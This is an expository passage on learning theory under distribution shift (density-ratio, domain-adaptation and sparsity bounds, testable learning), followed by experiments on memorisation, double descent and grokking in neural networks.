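The density ratio is the probability of an input in deployment divided by its probability in testing. If this ratio is at most w for every input, the deployment error is at most w times the test error. The bound assumes that each input's correct answer stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept shift.

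If a model has no failures in 10,000 independent tests, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. If some inputs are ten times as common in deployment, and none increase by more than that (w = 10), the limit rises to 0.3%, or from 3,000 to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. Developers need ten times as many failure-free tests to keep the limit at 0.03%. The failure rate itself grows tenfold only in the worst case, when all the inputs that cause failures become ten times as common. Under label shift, w is easy to calculate. If melanomas make up 2% of lesions at the clinic that tested a classifier and 16% at the clinic that uses it, w is 8, and the error rate grows eightfold only if all the classifier's mistakes were on melanomas.

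Inputs of a new kind are much more damaging. Suppose that 2% of deployment inputs belong to a kind that the developers never tested, and the other 98% follow the test distribution. The model might fail on all of the new ones, so the limit is

0.98 × 0.03% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.03%

That allows about 203,000 failures in 10 million uses, nearly all of them on the new inputs. No finite w covers this case, and more tests on familiar inputs cannot bring the limit below 2%.

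A practitioner can sometimes show that a proposed w is too small. If smartphone photographs make up 2% of deployment images and none of 10,000 test images, their share of the test distribution is probably below 0.03%, which would make w at least 67. Confirming a value of w is much harder, because samples can miss rare inputs that have a high ratio. For example, a kind of input that makes up 0.02% of deployment and 0.0001% of testing has a ratio of 200, but it would probably appear in neither 10,000 test items nor a sample of 1,000 deployment inputs.

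Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the rule for training data, in which the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to w. They add that this version does not cover most of the cases people care about, because deployment usually includes inputs, such as the yellow pixel, that could never have occurred in training.

Developers can lower the ratio by giving unusual cases more weight in training, but this can also worsen generalisation. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied models that infer a task from a few examples in the prompt. They compared light-tailed training distributions, in which extreme tasks are very rare, with heavy-tailed ones, in which they are only fairly rare. A value more than five units from the centre has a probability of about one in 1.7 million under the standard normal distribution,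 but 1.5% under a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. In their theory, heavier tails help a model identify the right task after a shift but worsen generalisation when training data are scarce. Their experiments were on numerical tasks such as predicting random processes, so the size of the trade-off for ordinary text is an open question.

### A bound that uses unlabelled deployment data

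A new clinic may have thousands of photographs before it has any confirmed diagnoses. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation. The analyst chooses a class of classifiers with VC dimension d and collects m′ unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the class satisfies

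deployment error ≤ training-distribution error + D + 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′) + λ

The training-distribution error is the error of h on new cases from the old source, which a held-out test can estimate.

D is the discrepancy between the training and deployment samples of inputs. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the inputs in each sample, and D is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of classifiers. D can be computed without diagnoses, because it depends only on whether two classifiers agree with each other.

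The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the samples. For a linear classifier with ten inputs, where d is 11, the term is about 60 percentage points with 10,000 images from each clinic and 7 points with a million. For a large network, with d in the millions, it would be far above 100%.

The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of training-distribution error and deployment error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well on both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. The new user's mail may look different, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam, so λ should be small. If the new clinic has different diagnostic criteria, λ may be large even if its photographs closely resemble the training photographs.

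The proof compares h with the jointly best classifier, h\*. When h is wrong in deployment, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most D higher than in training, and when they disagree in training, at least one of them must be wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training-distribution error, plus D, plus the errors of h\* on the two distributions, which sum to λ. For example, if the training-distribution error is 5%, D is 10 points and λ is 4%, the limit is 19% before the allowance for sampling.

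To estimate D, the analyst can label every training image "old" and every deployment image "new" and train a separate classifier, called the separator, to tell them apart. The separator must come from a particular class, in which each member picks out the inputs on which some two of the original classifiers disagree. D equals 1 minus the sum of the error rates of the best separator in that class on old and new images. For most classes, nobody knows how to find the best separator in a reasonable time, so practitioners use the best one they can train. If that one is worse, the estimate of D is too low.

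D can also be large when the model makes no mistakes in deployment. The rules x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ always agree in training but always disagree in deployment, so any class that contains both has D = 1, the maximum. The bound is then useless even for a model that has learned x₁, the correct rule. Aaronson and colleagues object to the whole approach for this reason, since one irrelevant pixel can raise D to its maximum.

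### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can, in general, get round these terms by studying the unlabelled deployment inputs before choosing a classifier. They showed that under covariate shift, in which the right answer for a given input stays the same, neither a small D nor a small λ is enough on its own to guarantee success. Both results hold for every algorithm that has no labelled deployment examples.

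The example with a small D places points along a line, alternating between the two distributions. The training points all have label 0 and the deployment points all have label 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right, so any two of them disagree on an interval. With 1,000 points from each distribution, every interval's share of the training points is within 0.1 percentage points of its share of the deployment points, so D is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point has different labels in the two distributions. But an algorithm that fits the training data predicts 0 almost everywhere, so it is wrong on nearly every deployment point.

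To see why no other algorithm is safe, imagine a second world in which the deployment points have label 0. The labelled training sample and the unlabelled deployment sample are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm has no information to distinguish them. A classifier's errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The worlds differ only in λ, which is close to 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

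The XOR example illustrates the case of a small λ. The true rule is x₁ in one world and x₁ XOR x₂ in the other. In each world, the true rule is perfect in both training and deployment, so the labels are consistent and λ is 0. The data are again identical in both worlds and the two errors add up to 100%, this time because D is 1.

If D and λ are both small, the bound gives a useful guarantee even without assuming covariate shift. Researchers can measure the training-distribution error with held-out data and estimate D with unlabelled data, but λ depends on the correct answers in deployment. The theorems are about the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues say that both animals and machines successfully adapt to new domains in practice, and they see the challenge as finding assumptions that explain why.

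Ben-David and colleagues note that the examples still work when the training and deployment points overlap, because one can give every point a tiny probability under both distributions without changing the result. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The number of possible photographs is enormous. They also found settings in which most of the required examples can be unlabelled deployment data, which costs much less than diagnoses.

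The same obstacle affects two popular remedies. One is to reweight the training examples so that those resembling deployment inputs count for more. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* includes pairs of tasks that the algorithm cannot tell apart, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. The other remedy is to train a network so that its internal representation of the inputs has the same distribution in training and deployment. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a counterexample in which the representations match and the training error is low, yet the network fails in deployment. The XOR rule can also provide a counterexample. If x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then so is x₁ XOR x₂, whether x₂ is 0 or 1. A network that represents each input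 only by x₁ XOR x₂ has perfectly matched representations and no training error, but it is wrong every time in deployment.

When the correct output for a given input changes between training and deployment, more training data can make a model worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analysed ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the simplest case, the true line has a slope of 1 in training and κ in deployment. With no data, the model predicts zero everywhere, and its squared error in deployment at x = 1 is κ². With unlimited data, it learns a slope of 1, and that error is (1 − κ)². Training on unlimited data therefore helps only if κ is above one half. If the slope falls to 0.3, the untrained model has an error of 0.09 and the fully trained one 0.49.

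Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar threshold for many features of equal variance. If some features keep their effect and the others lose it entirely, more data helps only when the features that keep it carry more than half of the signal. They also trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Under strong concept shift, more examples made the predictions worse.

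### Rules that use only a few features

Aaronson and colleagues look for an assumption that would explain why the cat classifier survives a yellow pixel. They suppose that inputs arrive as n separate features and that the true rule f uses at most k of them. Such a rule is called k-sparse. The learner also considers only k-sparse rules. Their theorem covers a training set of size

m ≥ C × ((d + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε))

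where d is the VC dimension of the rules once the k features are fixed, and C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε, both on the training distribution and on any deployment distribution that matches it on the features that f or h uses. There are at most 2k of those features, and the distribution of the rest can change in any way at all.

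The sample size follows from the ordinary theory. The k log n term arises because the relevant features aren't known in advance, and there are at most nᵏ ways to choose k of them. Because the term grows with the logarithm of n, going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it. The theorem doesn't specify C, so it shows how the required number of examples grows but not what that number is.

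Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If the joint distribution of those features is the same in deployment as in training, the rate of disagreement is the same too.

Matching on the true rule's features alone would not be enough. In the XOR example, the true rule uses only x₁, whose distribution can be identical in training and deployment, but the learned rule also uses x₂. The learner can also fail by choosing too simple a rule. Suppose the true rule is x₁ XOR x₂ and the learner, preferring simple rules, picks x₁. That rule fits the training data perfectly but fails in deployment because it ignores x₂. So the theorem doesn't prove that the simpler rule is right. If k is 1, the learner can discard the XOR rule only because it has assumed that the truth depends on a single feature. The same assumption excludes "grue", which depends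 on the date as well as the type of stone.

An approximate match is enough, and the density-ratio condition then has to hold only for the relevant features. If events defined on those features are at most ten times as likely in deployment as in training, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. This is a large improvement on requiring the condition for whole inputs, because the yellow pixel no longer matters. If no rule in the class fits perfectly, however, the guarantee again includes λ, along with the lowest training-distribution error that any rule in the class can reach.

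The condition is hard to apply to a neural network. The first layer usually mixes all the inputs together, so the network may depend at least slightly on every pixel, and the distribution of whole images would then have to match. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on k directions in the input space, each a weighted combination of pixels. Rotations and other linear changes to the data then no longer matter, though a recoding like XOR still does. The extension needs far more data, because the term k log n becomes k × n, where n is the number of input values. For k = 10 and the 150,528 pixel values of a 224-by-224 colour image, the term rises from about 119 to about 1.5 million.

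Even if an engineer could extract the directions that a network uses, they would also need to know the directions that the true rule uses to apply the theorem. For melanoma, that would mean knowing exactly which properties of a photograph determine whether a lesion is cancerous, and an engineer who knew that would have much less need for a trained classifier.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the idea with 2024 census survey data. They trained a linear model on people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used. They report balanced accuracy, averaged over five runs.

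| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 points while the held-out score in California barely changed, so a developer with only Californian data would not have seen the drop. The number of columns can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in Texas fell by more than 5 points between 672 and 702 columns, where the model used only slightly more information. Weakening the penalty also lets the coefficients grow, which could account for part of the loss. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association and don't claim to have checked their theorem's condition. The theorem concerns the joint distribution, but they compared the two states one column at a time, and they don't know which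 features the true rule uses.

### Learners that may refuse to certify

Theorists have also changed what they ask of the algorithm. In testable learning with distribution shift, introduced in 2024, the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. It may either accept and output a classifier or reject and give no guarantee. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out the two requirements, which must hold with high probability:

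- If the learner accepts, the classifier's deployment error is at most λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training-distribution error in the class and ε is a chosen tolerance.
- If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The second requirement stops the learner from rejecting everything, but the learner may still reject a harmless change, such as a new background colour. In the XOR example, a learner whose class contains both rules must reject, because λ and opt are 0 in both possible worlds and no classifier can have a low error in both.

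The known algorithms first train a classifier on the labelled data. They then multiply its predictions by simple products of the inputs, such as x₁ or x₁x₂, and compare the averages in the training and deployment samples. They reject if any average differs too much between the two. This test is enough when low-degree polynomials can closely bound every classifier in the class from above and below on the training distribution. In that case, if the averages agree, the trained classifier disagrees with any other classifier in the class at most slightly more often in deployment than in training. D might still be large, because it covers every pair of classifiers, but the proof of the earlier bound needs only the pairs that include the trained classifier. Typical results assume that the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) but assume nothing about the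 deployment distribution.

The learner may accept even when the labels have changed. If a clinic changes its diagnostic criteria but its photographs look the same, the learner must accept under the second requirement. The guarantee still holds because λ has increased, but nobody at the clinic can detect that increase from the photographs.

Stavropoulos tightens the first requirement with a benchmark called the shift multiaccuracy error. For each candidate classifier c in the class, compare how often h disagrees with c on deployment inputs with how often c is wrong on training examples. The benchmark is the largest excess of the first over the second:

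max over c of (P_deployment[h ≠ c] − P_training[c is wrong])

A small value of this benchmark means that h stays close, on deployment inputs, to every candidate that did well in training. The benchmark can be computed without deployment labels. The deployment error of h is at most the benchmark plus λ, which removes opt from the old guarantee. The proof compares h with the jointly best classifier.

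In the XOR example, both rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree on every deployment input. Whatever h predicts, its disagreements with the two rules add up to 100%, so the benchmark can't go below 50%. Guessing by coin toss achieves 50%. The unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to show that the training data don't determine which rule is correct.

Removing opt also fixes a weakness in the old definition. When the distribution has not shifted, λ is twice opt, so the old guarantee allowed three times the lowest possible error. If the best classifier in the class is wrong 5% of the time, the limit was 15% plus the tolerance, while the target in ordinary learning without a shift is 5%. The new benchmark lowers the direct guarantee to 10%, and a known procedure can convert a learner that meets it into an ordinary learner with error close to 5%.

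This conversion also gives a lower bound on computing time. A learner that meets the new benchmark with tolerance ε yields an ordinary learner with a tolerance of about √ε. For linear classifiers with d Gaussian inputs, ordinary learning to a tolerance of t takes at least d^Ω(1/t²) time, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. Setting t to √ε gives a bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for the new benchmark. If the exponent were exactly 1/ε, a problem with 100 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1 would take about 10²⁰ steps, and halving the tolerance would square that number. The best known algorithms take longer, with an exponent of roughly 1/ε². The lower bound applies to algorithms that use data only through averages, including gradient descent and many other common methods. It comes from the difficulty of ordinary learning with imperfect labels, so it holds even when the distribution hasn't changed.

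The amount of data needed depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels on very large training sets, so the positive part of this result cannot certify them with training sets of that size.

### What a practitioner can check

| Result | What it assumes | What is checkable without deployment labels |
|---|---|---|
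| Density-ratio rule | Right answers stay the same, and nothing becomes more than w times likelier | A sample can show that w is too small, but seldom that it is large enough |
| Domain-adaptation bound | One classifier in the class does well in both places | D in principle, though the best separator is hard to find; not λ |
| Sparsity theorem | The true rule uses few features, and their joint distribution matches, as does that of the learned rule's features | The learned rule's features in a simple model; not the true rule's |
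| Testable learning | The training inputs have a suitable distribution, and λ is small | Whether the inputs have shifted in a way that matters to the class; not λ |

Experts can sometimes supply information that is missing from the data. A dermatologist may know that a new camera doesn't change what counts as a melanoma, which is a reason to expect a small λ. The theorems take this medical judgement as given.

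Labelled deployment cases would resolve this, but the bounds would then hardly be needed, because the model could be tested on those cases directly. Estimating λ means searching the whole class for a classifier that does well on both the training and deployment data, and the number of labels required grows with the capacity of the class. Testing the finished model takes far fewer labels. With 1,000 confirmed diagnoses from the new clinic, the usual margin of 3.9 points applies however much the clinic's photographs differ from the training photographs, as long as its patients, cameras and diagnostic criteria stay the same.

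## Experiments on when models store examples and when they learn rules

None of the theorems so far predicts which of the many rules that fit the training data a network will learn. Experimenters study this by controlling the data. If they attach random labels to images, there is no rule to find, so a network can get the training labels right only by storing them. If they generate the data from a known rule, such as arithmetic, they can see when during training the network starts to get unseen cases right.

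### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers twice, first on the true labels and then on random ones. They trained most of the networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They kept the architecture, optimiser and settings the same, and the runs described here used no added regularisation.

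| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | True | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | Random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

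Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, even though nobody had tuned its settings for the task.

At the time, researchers usually credited good generalisation either to the model family or to regularisation, which refers to methods that discourage complicated solutions. The experiment undermined both explanations. Any measure of capacity that depends only on the function class, such as VC dimension, has the same value whether the labels are true or random, so it cannot explain why small Inception's test accuracy was 14 points below its training accuracy with true labels but 90 points below with random ones. Nor does it help to suppose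 that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network confined to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels, which these networks fitted almost perfectly.

Regularisation helped the networks generalise, but they also generalised without it. Small Inception's test accuracy rose from 85.8% without regularisation to 89.1% with random cropping of the images and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. Most of the networks could still fit random labels with weight decay, although small AlexNet could not.

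Memorising the random labels took little storage. A random label with ten possible values carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of small Inception's parameters. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values, that comes to about 103,000 parameters. Like the skin classifier, these networks had ample room for every label, but that doesn't show that a network trained on the true labels has memorised them.

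A network can also store some examples and learn a rule from others. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose gradually with that share instead of jumping to 90%. The networks had stored the wrong labels and still learned much of the pattern in the others. Even when all the labels are random, networks learn more than the individual examples. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the networks had learned something about images in general.

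### Counting the bits that a model stores

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used compression to estimate how much a model stores. A program can use a language model's predictions to compress a passage to about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives the passage. If the passage takes fewer bits with the model's help than without it, the model holds some information about the passage.

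Some of that information may be general. A model that can do arithmetic gives a high probability to the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ even if it never saw the sum in training. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the general pattern in the data:

memorised bits = log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/max(p_ref, p_trained))

If the reference model encodes a passage in 40 bits and the trained model encodes it in 15, the trained model has memorised 25 bits about that passage. If the trained model needs 45 bits, it has memorised none, because the formula uses whichever model compresses the passage better. The result depends on the reference model, because a weak one makes ordinary knowledge of the language look like memorisation.

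Morris and colleagues measured how much transformers can memorise by training them on datasets of random strings. The strings had 64 tokens, each chosen with equal probability from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carries 11 bits and a string exactly 704. Since no string helps to predict another, anything a model learns about them is memorisation. The models stored nearly all of the small datasets, but as the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 strings.

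That is 3.65 bits per parameter. Across models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, the figure ranged from 2.9 to 3.9, and Morris and colleagues summarise it as about 3.6. This measurement is a lower limit on what the parameters could hold, because training may not find the most efficient way to use them.

These models kept each parameter in 16 bits but could memorise an average of only 3.51 bits per parameter, about a fifth of the available space. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised this capacity by only 9%, to 3.83 bits per parameter. A model's file size is therefore a poor measure of how much it has memorised.

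Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with passages from web pages, after removing duplicates. A model can lower its loss on these passages either by memorising them or by learning how English works. As the dataset grew, the amount the model memorised rose until it approached the model's capacity, then fell. The loss on new text began to fall at about the same point, roughly 100,000 passages for these models. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what the passages have in common.

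They also tested whether models could complete a passage from its first 32 tokens. With enough training data, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen. A model that reproduces a sentence from its training data has not necessarily memorised it, since some sentences are easy to predict.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, so the model has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues give the size of the text as about 7 terabytes, which is about 2,000 times the model's capacity. Seven terabytes seems low, since it allows less than half a byte per token, and the uncompressed text must be several times larger.

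The model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of its training text word for word. But we can infer little about any particular passage from this average, because a model may use its capacity unevenly. If a compressed novel takes 150 kilobytes, 3.6 gigabytes could hold 24,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that a rate measured on models with under 7 million parameters holds for one a thousand times larger. Morris and colleagues tested a related prediction on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used capacity and dataset size to predict how well an outsider could use the model's loss to tell training passages from new ones, and most of their predictions were close.

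### Why test error can fall, rise and fall again

According to textbooks, test error falls as a model grows because it captures more of the pattern, then rises because it starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error falls a second time as the model keeps growing. Belkin and colleagues made the effect widely known in 2018, though *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades and notes that it also appears in linear models and random forests.

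*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) reports that test error peaks where the model can only just fit its training data. Murphy's degree-20 polynomial swings wildly because only one choice of coefficients passes through all 21 data points, including their noise. With more coefficients than points, many curves fit perfectly, and a training method that favours small coefficients can pick a smoother one.

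Linear regression allows an exact calculation. Take d independent input features with a standard normal distribution, n training examples and noise with variance σ². When there are several perfect fits, the method chooses the one with the smallest coefficients. Noise in the training labels then adds, on average, this much to the squared error on new data:

- σ² · n / (d − n − 1) if n is less than d − 1
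- σ² · d / (n − d − 1) if n is greater than d + 1

With 100 features and a noise variance of 1, the added error is about 1 for 50 examples, 10 for 90, 11 for 110, and 1 for 200. Going from 50 examples to 90 therefore makes the predictions much worse, unless the signal is strong enough that learning from the extra examples reduces the error by more than the noise adds.

Double descent can also appear as training goes on. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) shows both forms in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that the effect is strongest when researchers add wrong labels, known as label noise, and weaker when they stop training early.

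Developers routinely stop training early, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests is one reason double descent generally does not appear when they compare language models of different sizes. The paper also warns that parameter count may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* points out that larger models along the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be easier to compress. The compression bounds for data from the same source give such models better guarantees even though they have more parameters.

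Morris and colleagues measured, in bits, where the peak occurs. Loss on new data rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the information exceeded it. The pattern held for random strings, whose information content they knew exactly, and for text, whose information content they estimated. By that measure, a modern language model trained on thousands of times more text than it can store is far past the peak.

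### A network that learned to add on a circle

Sometimes a network fits its training data long before it can handle new cases. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained on parts of tables of simple operations. The networks got every training example right while doing no better than chance on the rest of the table. After much more training, their accuracy on the rest rose to 100%. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking, and found that networks with fewer training examples needed more training to generalise.

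One such operation is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 112 + 5 = 4. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on part of this table and worked out how it computed its answers.

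The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1.

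With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 1, an answer next to the correct one scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. Each value gives the correct answer the highest score, but the scores of the wrong answers vary with k, so adding them widens the gap between the correct answer and its closest competitor. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and by removing parts of the computation and measuring how performance changed.

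Because they knew the algorithm, they could measure how it developed during training, which went through three phases. The network first memorised the training examples. The rotation circuit then grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised part had been adding noise to the scores, so accuracy on new sums jumped only after that noise faded. A developer watching the test score would have seen no progress while most of the rule was forming.

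Networks can learn different rules for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit, which its discoverers named Pizza to contrast it with the original Clock. Both circuits solve the task, so we can't tell from a network's accuracy on the table which one it uses.

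Modular addition is also unusually easy to decode. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula to look for inside the network, so it relies on indirect signs, such as how few frequencies dominate the weights.

The delay between fitting the training data and generalising, known as grokking, depends on how the network is set up. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) compared training and test loss for networks with weights of different overall size. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly and generalise much later, once weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce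 grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks, so a network can learn a rule without a long delay.

### Time to memorise against time to generalise

If a network memorises first because it has enough capacity to, then grokking should begin at the smallest size at which the network can store all the training data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this with modular division. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. With a modulus of 113, 1 divided by 2 is 57, because 2 × 57 = 114, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of each division table and tested them on the other half.

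They first measured capacity much as Morris and colleagues had, by training on random data, and got 0.785 bits per parameter. For a modulus of 113, the calculation then runs as follows:

- There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 valid pairs, because division by zero is excluded, and half of them is 6,328.
- The network chooses each answer from 115 tokens (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so an arbitrary answer carries log₂ 115, or 6.85 bits.
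- Memorising the training answers takes 6,328 × 6.85, or about 43,300 bits.
- At 0.785 bits per parameter, that requires about 55,000 parameters.

Networks slightly too small to store all the training answers could still learn the whole table, including the unseen half, so they must have learned something more compact than a list. Surprisingly, networks with ample room to memorise the answers also generalised without delay.

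Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times, measured in epochs (passes through the training data). The memorisation time is how long a network takes to fit random data with the same number of bits. The generalisation time is how long it takes to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. If the network finds the rule sooner than it would memorise the answers, it generalises at once, however much spare capacity it has.

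Both times fall as networks grow, but the memorisation time falls faster. Let P be the number of parameters, p the modulus, and f the share of the network's capacity that the training answers would fill. Song and Ye fitted these curves:

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

For a modulus of 113, the curves give the following estimates.

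| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 104 | 101 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |

A network that is nearly full takes a very long time to memorise, because f appears in the exponent. As a result, the smallest networks learn neither the training answers nor the rule, medium-sized ones generalise immediately, and large ones memorise first and generalise later. A network must have enough capacity to memorise the training answers, but capacity doesn't determine whether it memorises them before it generalises.

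The crossing point is better at ranking moduli by the network size at which grokking begins than at predicting that size. Song and Ye ran ten versions of each network and counted grokking as consistent only if all ten showed a delay. Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, the size at which consistent grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which the two measured times crossed. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing. For a modulus of 113, all ten runs already showed a delay at about 138,000 parameters, where generalisation still came first on the fitted curves, although the shortest delay was only two epochs.

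Part of the mismatch may come from how they measured memorisation. They scored training accuracy while dropout, which randomly disables some of the network's units, was on. Scoring the same networks without dropout made measured memorisation two to fourteen times faster, which would move the crossing to smaller networks. The random data had random inputs as well as random answers, so that data may be harder or easier to store than a division table with the same number of bits.

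Song and Ye tested one prediction from the curves on new data. A larger modulus means a bigger table, which takes longer to memorise, and above a modulus of about 168 the curves never cross, so no network of any size should grok consistently. None of the sizes they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. The main pattern also held when they changed the learning rate or the share of the table used for training, although the size of the error changed with the settings. Their tests of different starting weights and numbers of layers were inconclusive.

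### When the rule comes first

Morris and colleagues describe models as memorising until their capacity is full and only then starting to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute this order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They invented a small language with six categories of ten words each. Every sentence contains one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from the sixth category at the beginning or end. The five words from A to E can be combined in 100,000 ways, and the models trained on half of these combinations.

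Someone who knows nothing about the language needs 35.4 bits to specify a sentence, and someone who knows its rules but not the training set needs 20.9. A model that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for training sentences must have memorised something about them. Early in training, the number of bits needed for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.9 in models of all three sizes. Later, the largest model needed fewer than 20.9 bits for training sentences but steadily more for new ones. The smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits on both.

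Lack of capacity doesn't explain why the rule came first. Recording which half of the 100,000 cores appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. The largest model has roughly 200,000 parameters, so it could hold about 157,000 bits at Song and Ye's rate and over 700,000 at Morris and colleagues' rate. Memorising also had little benefit in this language. Learning the rules saves 14.5 bits per sentence. A model that had memorised every training sentence would still need 19.9 bits to specify one, only one bit fewer than a model that had learned only the rules.

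The two groups also measured different things. Morris and colleagues compared models after long training on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on one dataset. A model with a small dataset could learn general patterns early, then lose them as it memorised, and so appear at the end never to have generalised. Both sets of results could then be right, because capacity would describe the finished model but not the order in which it learned.

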